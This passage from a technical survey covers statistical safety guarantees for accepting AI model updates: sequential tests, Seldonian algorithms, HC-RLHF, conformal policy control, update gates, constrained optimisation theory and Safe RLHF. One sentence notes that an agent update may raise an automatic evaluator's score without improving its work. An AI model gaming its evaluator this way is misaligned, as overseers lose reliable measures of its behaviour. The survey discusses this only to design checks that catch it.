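*PACE* (2026) limits the chance of wrongly accepting each candidate and lets the tester stop at any time. A running score starts at 1 and changes with each comparison between the candidate and the current agent. The rule accepts the candidate only if the score reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, the score doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even if the tester checks the score after every comparison, which would raise the error rate of an ordinary test. But the chance of at least one wrong acceptance still grows with the number of candidates. *PACE* reports that a stricter correction across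 candidates sometimes missed a real improvement.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the chance of making any false acceptance from the expected share of acceptances that are false. Controlling the share is less strict. A 5% limit would allow about ten mistakes in every 200 accepted updates. That error rate may be tolerable when testing for small performance gains, as all three of these methods do, but it is a poor standard for a safety limit if one bad update could cause serious harm.

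### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, make the confidence test part of the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

Pr(J_C(a(D)) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a(D) is the system that algorithm a returns when it learns from a random dataset D. If many engineers each collected their own data and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, at most about 5% of them would get a system over the limit.

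A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate that should perform well and pass the safety test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found" and keep the existing system.

The split matters because an optimiser that searches through many systems is likely to find one that looks safe by luck on the data used for the search. Thomas and colleagues show that if the same data are used both to choose the system and to test it, the chance of returning an unsafe one can be as high as δ times the number of possible systems.

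They tested the approach on records from 43,303 university students, predicting grades from nine entrance-exam scores. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The constrained algorithms, which used the t-test, kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points with about 95% probability.

In a second experiment, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient and was required not to make low blood sugar more common. It met this requirement in all 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this.

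An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is technically Seldonian, so a useful comparison must also include how often each algorithm finds a solution. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of returned systems that are unsafe. If every candidate is unsafe, 100 runs might produce 95 rejections and five acceptances, and all five accepted systems would be unsafe. An engineer should therefore be suspicious of a candidate that passes after a long series of rejections.

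### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian design to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF and trains the candidate with a Lagrange multiplier under a deliberately strict constraint:

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ d

The number K is larger when the training batches or the safety test is small. The extra margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the safety test, in which it answers held-out prompts. HC-RLHF returns the candidate only if a t-test bound on its average cost is within the limit.

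They prove that the method returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ, assuming that the test prompts are independent, the average of their scores is normally distributed, and users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The normality assumption is reasonable for thousands of prompts. But as written, the algorithm compares the bound with zero, so the proof covers only a limit of d = 0. For any other limit, the test would have to subtract d from the scores first.

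Even with d = 0, the guarantee covers only the average score, so individual responses can still be unsafe. The training also doesn't determine where zero lies. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only to judge which of two responses is more harmful, and adding 5 to every score would leave those comparisons unchanged. A certified average below zero therefore doesn't show that the typical response is safe.

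They ran 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and δ = 0.1, and none returned a model over the limit. That is just enough to support a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence. But every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can stop an unsafe model.

In a comparison using Llama3.2-3B, with 4,000 examples reserved for the safety test, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits tried (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest. Each limit had only one trial. HC-RLHF's stricter training constraint probably explains this difference better than its final test, which can only reject a model.

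HC-RLHF didn't appear to sacrifice helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged its responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged them less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

### Conformal policy control

A safe policy and a better but untested one can also be blended. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action. If π_0 is the safe policy and π the new one, the blended policy chooses action a in situation x with probability proportional to

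min(π(a | x), β π_0(a | x))

A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy. Suppose a robot's safe policy takes a shortcut on 10% of trips, and its new policy would take it on 80%. The shortcut leads to a violation 30% of the time, and the usual route never does.

| Policy | Trips by the shortcut | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 10% | 3% |
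| β = 1 | 33% | 10% |
| β = 2 | 50% | 15% |
| New policy | 80% | 24% |

With a risk limit α of 10%, the robot could use β = 1. In practice the 30% is unknown, so the method estimates the risk of each β from the safe policy's past results. If a blended policy would take an action three times as often as the safe policy, each past result of that action counts three times as much. The calculation also adds one imaginary result with the worst possible loss. The method starts with a small β, increases it, and stops before the estimated risk exceeds α.

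If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε

The number ε measures the relative change in the chosen β if one data point were replaced. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145. The theorem assumes that the initial policy's risk is at most α and that the data weights are exact. Exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments approximate them.

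This guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one because it limits only the average loss over situations and possible past datasets. With a limit of 10%, one dataset in ten could lead to a policy with a 50% violation rate, as long as the other nine led to an average of about 5.6%. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 could return a policy over the limit for at most 5% of datasets.

An engineer can change the risk limit without retraining. The system draws actions from one of the two policies and randomly rejects some of them so that the rest follow the blend of the two.

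Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data for three prediction tasks. It kept violations at the target of 20% and reduced prediction error, sometimes by more than the unrestricted policy did. They also tested it on simulated molecule design, where a violation meant proposing an invalid sequence. Without control, over 80% of proposals became invalid. Risk limits somewhat above 60% slightly improved the final designs because fewer tests were wasted. Such limits make sense when a violation wastes a test, but they would be far too loose if a violation injured someone.

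A related method from the same paper filters uncertain claims out of medical answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below every target tested and retained at least as many true claims as the competing methods.

### Gates for model and agent updates

The best evidence on how acceptance rules affect real updates concerns performance. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) studied updates to classifiers, such as a new decision threshold or a combination of several models. The usual practice is to pick the best of many options on a validation set and accept it if it scores higher there than the current model. This makes the update look better than it is, because the same data are used to choose and judge it.

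BRIDGE divides the data into three parts. It uses two parts to choose an update and the third to test it, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It combines the results and resamples them 20,000 times to measure how much the gain varies. It accepts an update only if at least 95% of the resampled gains exceed 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sunaryono compared several rules on 11 new datasets and used separate data to check whether each accepted update was a real improvement. The last column shows how many accepted updates had a true gain above 0.005.

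| Rule | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Worthwhile updates accepted per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Any validation gain | 19.1% | 59.5 |
| Fixed minimum gain | 5.8% | 28.7 |
| t-test, choosing and judging on separate data | 2.3% | 29.8 |
| One third of the data held out for testing | 1.3% | 13.4 |
| BRIDGE | 1.1% | 24.9 |

BRIDGE nearly eliminated false improvements but rejected more than half of the worthwhile updates that the usual rule accepted. It kept almost twice as many worthwhile updates as holding out a third of the data did, at a similar error rate. The other rule that separated choosing an update from judging it also did well, so much of the benefit seems to come from that separation.

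Most of the wrongly accepted updates had small validation gains. On these datasets, 459 updates had a gain of at most 0.01. The usual rule accepted all of them, including 164 that were not improvements, while BRIDGE accepted none.

BRIDGE tests only the performance measure the engineer chooses, so passing its test doesn't show that an update is safe. In a retrospective study of 12 clinical tasks, it accepted 1,199 updates, all of which improved a measure that balances correct alerts against false ones. But the updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000. A hospital that couldn't handle this workload would need a separate limit on it.

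*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) directly tests the safety of changes to the written instructions that guide Kicker, a personal health assistant. The gate accepts new instructions only if their measured risk is at most 0.1 and no higher than that of the current version. They must also meet a usefulness requirement, and a confirmed failure on a test of unauthorised disclosure blocks the update. If no new version passes, Kicker keeps its current instructions.

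The researchers tried two deliberately risky changes on three language models. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, twelve on grounds of risk and eight on grounds of usefulness. On Qwen3-14B, accepting the changes without the gate would have raised violations from 21 in 140 attack tests to 39 for one change and 55 for the other. Since both changes were risky by design, the high rejection rate doesn't show how the gate would treat good updates.

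In another experiment, the method repaired a risky update before testing it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, this cut violations from 9 in 84 attack tests to none, and the assistant completed all of its tasks safely. A broad handwritten rule about the owner's authority achieved the same result. Kicker states that the gate provides no statistical safety guarantee. Zero violations in 84 independent tests would still be compatible with a violation rate of up to 3.5%, and these tests provide less evidence because they were three repeats of 28 cases.

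### Slow drift

A rule that compares each update only with the previous version can permit a slow decline in safety. For example, it might allow each update to raise the violation rate by 0.1 percentage points because its tests can't reliably detect smaller increases. After fifty updates, the rate could be five points higher, although no single update looked harmful. Sunaryono mentions the same problem in the approval of medical devices, where researchers call it bio-creep.

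Testing every update against the absolute limit d prevents the decline from passing that limit, apart from testing errors. For abilities without a natural limit, Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version. The candidate must improve on the current system in at least one main objective and not fall too far below the reference in any protected ability. Changing the reference requires a separate test, and the losses allowed at each change add up, so five changes to the reference that each allow a one-point loss could lower an ability by five points.

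Lonkar also rechecks the evaluator for every candidate update, using new examples that a trusted procedure has also scored, because an update may change an agent's style in a way that raises an automatic evaluator's score without improving the agent's work. Lonkar supports the framework with proofs and a simulation but has not tested it on a real agent.

### Reusing test data

Test data lose their value when they influence the next candidate. If an engineer uses the failed cases to fix the model and runs the same test again, the new model may pass because it has learned those cases. Lonkar therefore requires fresh test data for every modified candidate.

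An engineer can safely reuse a test instead of collecting fresh data for each candidate if training learns only whether each candidate passed. Ten pass-or-fail results can lead to at most 1,023 different candidates, so dividing the 5% error among all of them covers every possible run. For a 1% limit on the violation rate, each candidate must then complete the same 988 trials without a violation. Ten separate tests on fresh data would need 528 trials each, or 5,280 in total. The 988 trials are no longer enough once someone looks at the individual failures.

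*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) permits unlimited reuse of the validation data by restricting the models instead. Its rule accepts an edit only if the validation error falls by more than 2ε + τ and the new model belongs to a class of limited complexity, where ε bounds the difference between validation error and true error for every model in the class. Each accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ, with high probability. But for a class as flexible as large neural networks, ε would usually be too large for any realistic edit to pass.

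## What survives non-convex losses, noisy estimates and new data

Most of the guarantees so far require a convex problem, exact measurements, or both. Training a neural network is a non-convex problem with noisy measurements, and the limit also has to hold for people and prompts that were not in the training data. Non-convexity, noise and new data each weaken the guarantees in a different way.

### What a non-convex guarantee promises

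In a non-convex problem, theory can usually promise only that training approaches a point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. At such a point, no small step within the limit brings a first-order gain in reward. With a single cost limit, θ is a KKT point if some multiplier λ satisfies:

- g_R = λ g_C, so any small step that gains reward also raises the cost, unless λ is zero
- λ ≥ 0
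- J_C(θ) ≤ d
- λ (J_C(θ) − d) = 0, so λ is zero unless the cost is exactly at the limit

In the two-parameter example, the best feasible point (1, 1) has g_R = (2, 0) and g_C = (1, 0), so it satisfies the KKT conditions with λ = 2. In a convex problem, every KKT point is a global optimum. In the non-convex cosine problem with a limit of 0.5, the best point, π/6, is a KKT point, but so is x = 0. At x = 0, the reward gradient and the cost are both zero, so λ = 0 satisfies every condition even though the loss is at its maximum.

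The best feasible point can also fail to be a KKT point. Suppose the reward is x, the cost is x² and the limit is 0. Only x = 0 is feasible and therefore best, but the reward gradient there is 1 and the cost gradient is 0, so no λ satisfies the KKT conditions. A regularity condition rules this out. With one limit, it is enough that the cost gradient is not zero where the cost equals the limit. With several, some direction must reduce every cost that is at its limit. Without regularity, a multiplier method may never settle. In this example, the best response to λ is x = 1/(2λ), which approaches 0 only as λ grows without bound.

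Approaching a KKT point can also take far more data than solving a convex problem. For non-smooth, weakly convex problems, Yang, Li and colleagues aimed to match the best known complexity, which grows as 1/ε⁶ for an accuracy of ε. At that rate, making ε ten times smaller would take a million times as much computation, compared with a hundred times at the usual convex rate.

### Getting stuck over the limit

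Training can also stop at an infeasible point. Suppose the reward is −(x − 5)², the cost is the smaller of x² and (x − 4)² + 2, and the cost limit is 1. The cost has two local minima, 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 4. Only points from −1 to 1 are feasible, and the best of them is x = 1.

If training starts at x = 3, it is already in the wrong valley:

- A switching method is always over the limit, so it takes only cost-reducing steps and ends at x = 4.
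- A multiplier method also approaches x = 4, while λ grows without end.
- A hinge penalty with a weight of 16 stops at x ≈ 4.06, although the global optimum of the penalized objective is at x = 1.

The point x = 4 is an infeasible stationary point, where the cost is over the limit but its gradient is zero. Every small step from x = 4 makes the violation worse. The point π/2 in the cosine problem is also an infeasible stationary point, but a small step back from it reduces the violation slightly.

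Convergence theorems often exclude such points by assumption. For example, Yang, Li and colleagues require a lower bound on the violation's gradient. To avoid these points, an engineer can try several random starting points, or start from a feasible system and keep only feasible updates. A run that starts at x = 0 and takes small steps ends at x = 1.

### How noise distorts a penalty

Noise causes trouble even in convex problems. A weighted sum or a Lagrangian contains a term that multiplies the cost by a number. The estimate of this term is unbiased if batches overestimate the cost as much as they underestimate it, because the errors cancel over many steps.

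The errors do not cancel in a hinge penalty on the batch average. Suppose the true excess is 0 and each batch is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The hinge gives 0.1 for one and 0 for the other, so with a weight of 1 the average penalty is 0.05 when it should be 0. The squared excess that a quadratic penalty uses averages 0.005 instead of 0. *Stochastic Gauss-Newton Algorithms for Nonconvex Compositional Optimization* (2020) writes a constraint on an average as this kind of hinge. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Primal Dual Algorithms for Empirical Composition Optimization* (2019) explains that sampling the inner and outer averages together gives biased gradients for such nested averages.

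This bias changes where training ends. In the two-parameter example, an exact hinge puts x at 1 for every weight above 2. With noise of ±0.1, the penalty switches on in only half of the batches while x is between 0.9 and 1.1, so its average push is half the weight. With a weight of 3, that push is 1.5, which is weaker than the reward gradient, so x drifts up to 1.1 and exceeds the limit. With a weight of 10, the push is 5, and x drifts down to 0.9, which is too cautious.

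The per-response hinge that Peng and colleagues use for language models avoids this bias, because a batch estimates an average of hinges without bias.

Multipliers have a milder problem. Ramirez and colleagues note that they fluctuate instead of settling when updated with batch estimates. Keeping each multiplier λ at or above zero also cuts off some of the negative errors, so λ stays slightly positive on average even when the true cost is a little below the limit. A smaller multiplier step size reduces both effects.

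### Reducing the bias

**Larger batches** reduce the bias of a hinge, but slowly. If the errors are roughly normal, the bias at the limit is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the batch average. That deviation shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so reducing the bias tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Rare events need especially large batches. With a collision rate of 1%, the average over 50 trips has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes 9,900 trips per update.

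**Running averages.** Training can keep an estimate u of the cost and update it with each batch:

u_new = (1 − β) u + β × (latest batch average)

With β = 0.1, the estimate is eventually as steady as an average of 19 batches and needs no extra data. But it lags by about nine updates, so if the cost is rising by 0.01 per update, the estimate is 0.09 too low. *Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent* (2014) bounds the error of such an estimate by one term for parameter movement and another for noise. A smaller β reduces the noise but increases the lag, so the parameters have to move more slowly.

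**Separate constraint batches.** The gradient of a quadratic penalty multiplies the excess by the cost gradient. Estimating both from the same sample can bias the product because their errors can be correlated. Suppose the cost is ax, where a is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and x and the limit are both 1. The true excess is 0, so the product should average 0. If one sample supplies both factors, the product is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 or −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, which averages 0.25. With separate samples, the average is 0. Using separate samples requires extra constraint data and doesn't remove the bias from setting negative excesses to zero. Training can avoid this cut-off by rewriting the limit as J_C + s = d, where the extra variable s cannot be negative.

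A convergence proof can also allow for some bias in the gradient estimates. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) bounds the bias and variance of its penalty gradient estimates and accounts for both in its proof.

All of these methods still need enough samples to measure the constraint accurately. Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh (2026), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints*, study methods that use only noisy function values. Testing two nearby systems on the same sample cancels much of the noise in the difference between their values, which helps to find a direction of improvement. But the noise in the constraint value itself doesn't cancel, and feasibility depends on that value. Abronin et al. prove that estimating it to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, even when the objective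 is strongly convex and needs only about 1/ε.

### From training data to new data

A system that meets its limits on the training data may exceed them on new data. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) defines success by performance on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system must perform within ε of the best feasible system and exceed no limit by more than ε. *Everywhere Learning* adapts this definition to constraints that must hold at every point.

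Enforcing the limits on the training average can fail this standard however much data there is. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two candidate systems. The better one is exactly at two limits, and the sampling errors in the two constraints always have opposite signs. One limit therefore always appears slightly violated, so training picks the other system, which has twice the loss. A small tolerance would readmit the better system, but it could also admit systems that break the true limits.

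They analyse the multiplier method instead, under these assumptions:

- The losses lie between 0 and B, and change at most M times as fast as the system's outputs.
- With high probability, every setting of the parameters has a training average within ζ of its true average.
- The network can match any blend of the functions it represents to within an average error of ν.
- Some system satisfies every limit with at least ξ to spare, on the training data and on the true distribution.
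- If the losses are non-convex, the task is classification, no single input has positive probability, and the set of blended functions includes any function that follows one member on some inputs and another member on the rest.

The last assumption provides the zero duality gap, much as mixing policies did in reinforcement learning. The theorem then bounds the difference between the best feasible loss and the value that the multiplier method finds by

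(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

and shows that some system that is optimal at the final multipliers exceeds each limit by at most its own ζ. Δ measures the size of the multipliers and is at most B/ξ. With B = M = 1, ν = 0.01, ζ = 0.02 and ξ = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 0.33. If the spare room ξ is only 0.01, the bound rises to 3.03, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1.

More data reduces ζ but not ν. A larger network reduces ν but usually increases ζ, because it can fit more accidental patterns. A model with a VC dimension of 1,000 can fit any labelling of some set of 1,000 examples. For such a model, one of their formulas gives a ζ of about 1 with 10,000 training examples. A fairness constraint on a small group is especially hard to guarantee because only that group's examples count towards its ζ.

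The theorem shows that a suitable system exists among those optimal at the final multipliers, but training may return a different one, as it did in the earlier two-action example. Chamon and colleagues therefore prove another guarantee, for a system picked at random from all those produced during the run. This guarantee assumes that training nearly minimises the Lagrangian at every step, which nobody can verify for a large network.

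The experiments updated the multiplier only once per pass through the data, without fully solving each problem. One experiment trained an image classifier with a limit on its loss on slightly altered images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. The final classifier was more accurate on normal images than one trained only on altered images, and considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier. However, training could take two to five times as many passes as training on altered images alone.

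*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) removes the part of the error that more data can't reduce. It uses kernel methods, which predict from similarities between examples, and lets the model class grow with the dataset, slowly enough that ζ still shrinks. The optimal value can then be learned to any accuracy. Satisfying the constraints is harder, because without convexity the best multipliers determine only the average constraint loss over several near-optimal models, not the loss of any one of them. The remaining violation depends on the problem and vanishes if the dual function is smooth at its optimum. The result assumes that the models found from data behave well in the limit, and it doesn't cover neural networks trained by gradient descent.

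### Separate data for the multipliers

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, train the parameters on one dataset and update the multipliers on another. A network can overfit the first dataset so that it appears to satisfy the constraints there, but the violation still shows up on the second dataset and raises the multiplier.

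This gives a bound on constraint error that doesn't depend on network size. In the first algorithm, the multipliers come from a finite grid, and the training set alone determines which model goes with each grid point. The algorithm therefore uses the second dataset to choose among only a limited number of models. With eight constraints, losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples in the second dataset and an optimisation tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 0.055 at 95% confidence. The proof again requires a solver that gets close to the global minimum of the training objective.

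They also tested a simpler version without this guarantee, averaging results over 100 random splits. The table shows the largest constraint violation and the error rate on test data. A negative violation means the classifier satisfied every constraint with some margin.

| Dataset | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
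| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business matching | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult (income) | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Separate data reduced the violation on three of the four datasets but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of that drop probably comes from training the parameters on half as much data. In simulations, the method helped most with the largest networks, which overfit most easily. An engineer still needs a third dataset for a final confidence test.

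### A benchmark of constrained training

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared several algorithms on US census data. In the first experiment, a small network predicted whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The constraint required the average losses for white and non-white people to differ by at most 0.005.

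The experiments compared a switching method, Stochastic Ghost and two versions of the augmented Lagrangian. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step. One version of the augmented Lagrangian had a smoothing term that held the parameters near a running average. The baselines were ordinary training and training with a fixed fairness penalty. The validation results below come from five runs with the chosen settings, and the test results from ten.

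| Method | Validation loss | Constraint violation | Test error | Independence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.406 | 0.020 | 20.9% | 0.098 |
| Fixed fairness penalty | 0.539 | 0.004 | 21.1% | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.445 | 0.007 | 24.4% | 0.058 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.447 | 0.007 | 22.3% | 0.083 |
| Switching | 0.567 | 0.003 | 21.2% | 0.103 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 | 0.015 | 23.9% | 0.086 |

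The independence gap is half the difference between the two groups' rates of high-income predictions, so ordinary training left a difference of about 20 percentage points. Kliachkin and colleagues consider the augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. On the test data, the smoothed version improved all three of their fairness measures, which supports this view. The plain version had the smallest independence gap, but its gap on another measure, how often a given prediction is correct for each group, rose from 0.061 to 0.221.

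The switching method came closest to satisfying the constraint, but its independence gap was slightly larger than that of ordinary training. Equal average losses don't guarantee equal rates of high-income predictions, so an engineer who wants equal rates has to constrain them directly.

The 0.005 limit is also very small for a validation set of 1,792 people. Even if the groups were equally large and individual losses had a standard deviation of only 0.3, the sampling error in the difference between the groups' mean losses would be about 0.014, almost three times the limit. Small differences in the violation column are therefore weak evidence about which method is best.

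In the second experiment, the network predicted income in Virginia, and the loss for each of five marital-status groups had to stay within 0.05 of the group average. On the validation data, a well-tuned fixed penalty did as well as the constrained methods, with a loss of 0.512 and a violation of 0.001, but reducing its weight from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the violation to 0.030. With all four settings tried, the smoothed augmented Lagrangian had a loss between 0.530 and 0.542 and almost no violation. On the test data, the fixed penalty eventually broke the limit for divorced people.

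No algorithm in the comparison has a convergence guarantee for these problems, and Kliachkin and colleagues state that no existing algorithm has one for this general setting. The theory for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian requires linear constraints. The theory for Stochastic Ghost requires smooth functions, but the network's activation function, max(0, t), has a kink. The switching theory allows kinks but requires weak convexity, which rules out downward kinks like the ridge between the two valleys in the earlier example. A difference between two groups' losses can have such kinks because it subtracts one loss from the other.

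### Sequential quadratic programming

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) does more work at each step in the hope of needing fewer steps. It approximates the objective by a quadratic and each constraint by a straight line, then solves the resulting small problem exactly. A simple version chooses the step Δ as follows:

maximise ⟨g_R, Δ⟩ − ‖Δ‖² / (2τ), subject to J_Ci(θ) + ⟨g_Ci, Δ⟩ ≤ d_i for every i

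In the two-parameter example with τ = 0.5, a single step from (1.5, 0.5) reaches the best feasible point, (1, 1), and the small problem's multiplier is 2, the correct value of λ. Both results are exact because the approximation happens to match the real problem exactly. But at x = 4 in the two-valley example, the linear constraint becomes 2 ≤ 1, which no step satisfies. Stochastic Ghost loosens the constraints when this happens, but that doesn't move training out of the wrong valley.

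*Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming for Optimization with Functional Constraints* (Sanyal, Thomdapu and Rajawat, 2025) proves that its method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples for convex problems and 1/ε for strongly convex ones. These are the usual rates for multiplier methods. The proof doesn't require bounded gradients, but it does require exact values and gradients for the constraints, so only the objective may be noisy.

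With noisy constraints, the solution of the small problem is generally biased, for the same reason that a hinge is. Stochastic Ghost corrects this bias by combining solutions from batches of random size. The correction occasionally requires a very large batch and makes individual steps noisier. In the benchmark, Stochastic Ghost's loss and constraint values varied more than those of the other methods.

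The amount of extra computation depends on the number of constraints. Each constraint needs its own gradient, while a multiplier method can compute the gradient of the whole weighted sum in one pass. Solving the small problem can also take time proportional to the cube of the number of constraints. With a single safety limit, the small problem is trivial to solve and the method needs only two gradients per step. With a limit on every training example, the method is impractical for a large model. Ramirez and colleagues recommend considering SQP mainly outside large-scale deep learning.

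### Guarantees by method

| Method | Convex problem | Non-convex problem | Noisy measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | The best feasible system is optimal at the right weight, though others may tie | There may be no right weight | Gradient is unbiased |
| Hinge penalty | Exact above a threshold weight | Approaches a KKT point if the violation's gradient never vanishes over the limit | Biased unless the hinge applies to each sample |
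| Lagrange multiplier | The average system approaches the optimum | A random system from the run is nearly feasible on average if training nearly solves each Lagrangian problem | Gradient is unbiased, but the multiplier fluctuates |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Converges to the optimum | Reaches a strict local solution if it starts close enough | Quadratic term is biased without separate batches and an extra variable |
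| Switching | The average of systems that pass the cost test is nearly optimal | Approaches a nearly stationary point if the problem is weakly convex and regular | Errors near the limit trigger the wrong kind of step |
| Gradient projection | May stop anywhere on the trade-off curve | May stop where no small step helps both objectives | The projected step is biased |
| Trust region (CPO) | No stronger guarantee than in the non-convex case | Bounds the cost after each policy update, often loosely | The bound assumes exact gradients |
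| Acceptance rule | Every accepted system is feasible if the first one is, but training can stall | Same as in the convex case | Holds with a chosen probability if the tests allow for the number of candidates |
| SQP | Nearly optimal at the usual rates | Approaches a KKT point under smoothness and regularity conditions | Noise in the objective is manageable, but noisy constraints bias the step |

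## Training language models to be helpful within a harm limit

The most helpful reply to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. No formula measures helpfulness or harm in text, so developers train two additional models on human judgements. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Both models make mistakes, whereas a simulator can count collisions exactly.

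### Reward, cost and distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. With a harm limit, the problem becomes:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and r and c are the response's reward and cost scores. Trust-region methods use the KL divergence to limit a single update, but here it measures how far the model π has moved from its starting point π_ref over the whole run. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The KL term keeps the language fluent and discourages odd responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

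Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy for a given multiplier λ. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by

exp((r − λc) / β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, β is 1 and the limit on average cost is 0.1.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Cost | Probability at λ = 0 | Probability at λ = 3.49 |
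|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 50% | 2 | 1 | 78% | 10% |
| Safe general explanation | 30% | 1 | 0 | 17% | 72% |
| Refusal | 20% | 0 | 0 | 4% | 18% |

Without a multiplier, training makes the dangerous instructions more likely. A multiplier of 3.49 lowers the average cost to 0.1 and moves most of the probability to the safe explanation.

As in other policy learning, the multiplier method has no duality gap here if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses and some policy stays strictly below the harm limit. The KL term also ensures that each λ has a single best policy, which removes the ties that made the multiplier method jump between two actions in an earlier example.

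Because the average cost never rises as λ rises, bisection can find the right λ from responses sampled from the starting model, without a training run for each guess. Chittepu and colleagues find λ this way and leave the model unchanged. Their system generates several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. In their tests, this method came close to the results of fine-tuned models.

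### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) was the first paper to combine RLHF with a harm limit and a Lagrange multiplier. Paid annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

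Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels. The labels train it to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below, so zero marks the boundary between them. In a cost model trained on rankings alone, like the one in high-confidence RLHF, zero has no such meaning. Dai and colleagues also tried using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, which reduced harm much less.

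They wanted every response to meet the limit but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the others. After each step, the multiplier changes by

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ (average cost − d)

where α is a step size and the average cost comes from a running average. The logarithm keeps λ above zero. It also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, a multiplier of 1 rises by 0.083 in one step, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.0008. If λ shrinks during a long safe period, the penalty may therefore return late.

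Like Stooke and colleagues, they divide the combined reward and cost by 1 + λ. If the KL term were only in the reward, this division would weaken it as λ grew, so they put half of it in the reward and half in the cost, which keeps its weight the same at every λ.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B. In each round, annotators labelled new responses and the team trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded. By human judgement, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose.

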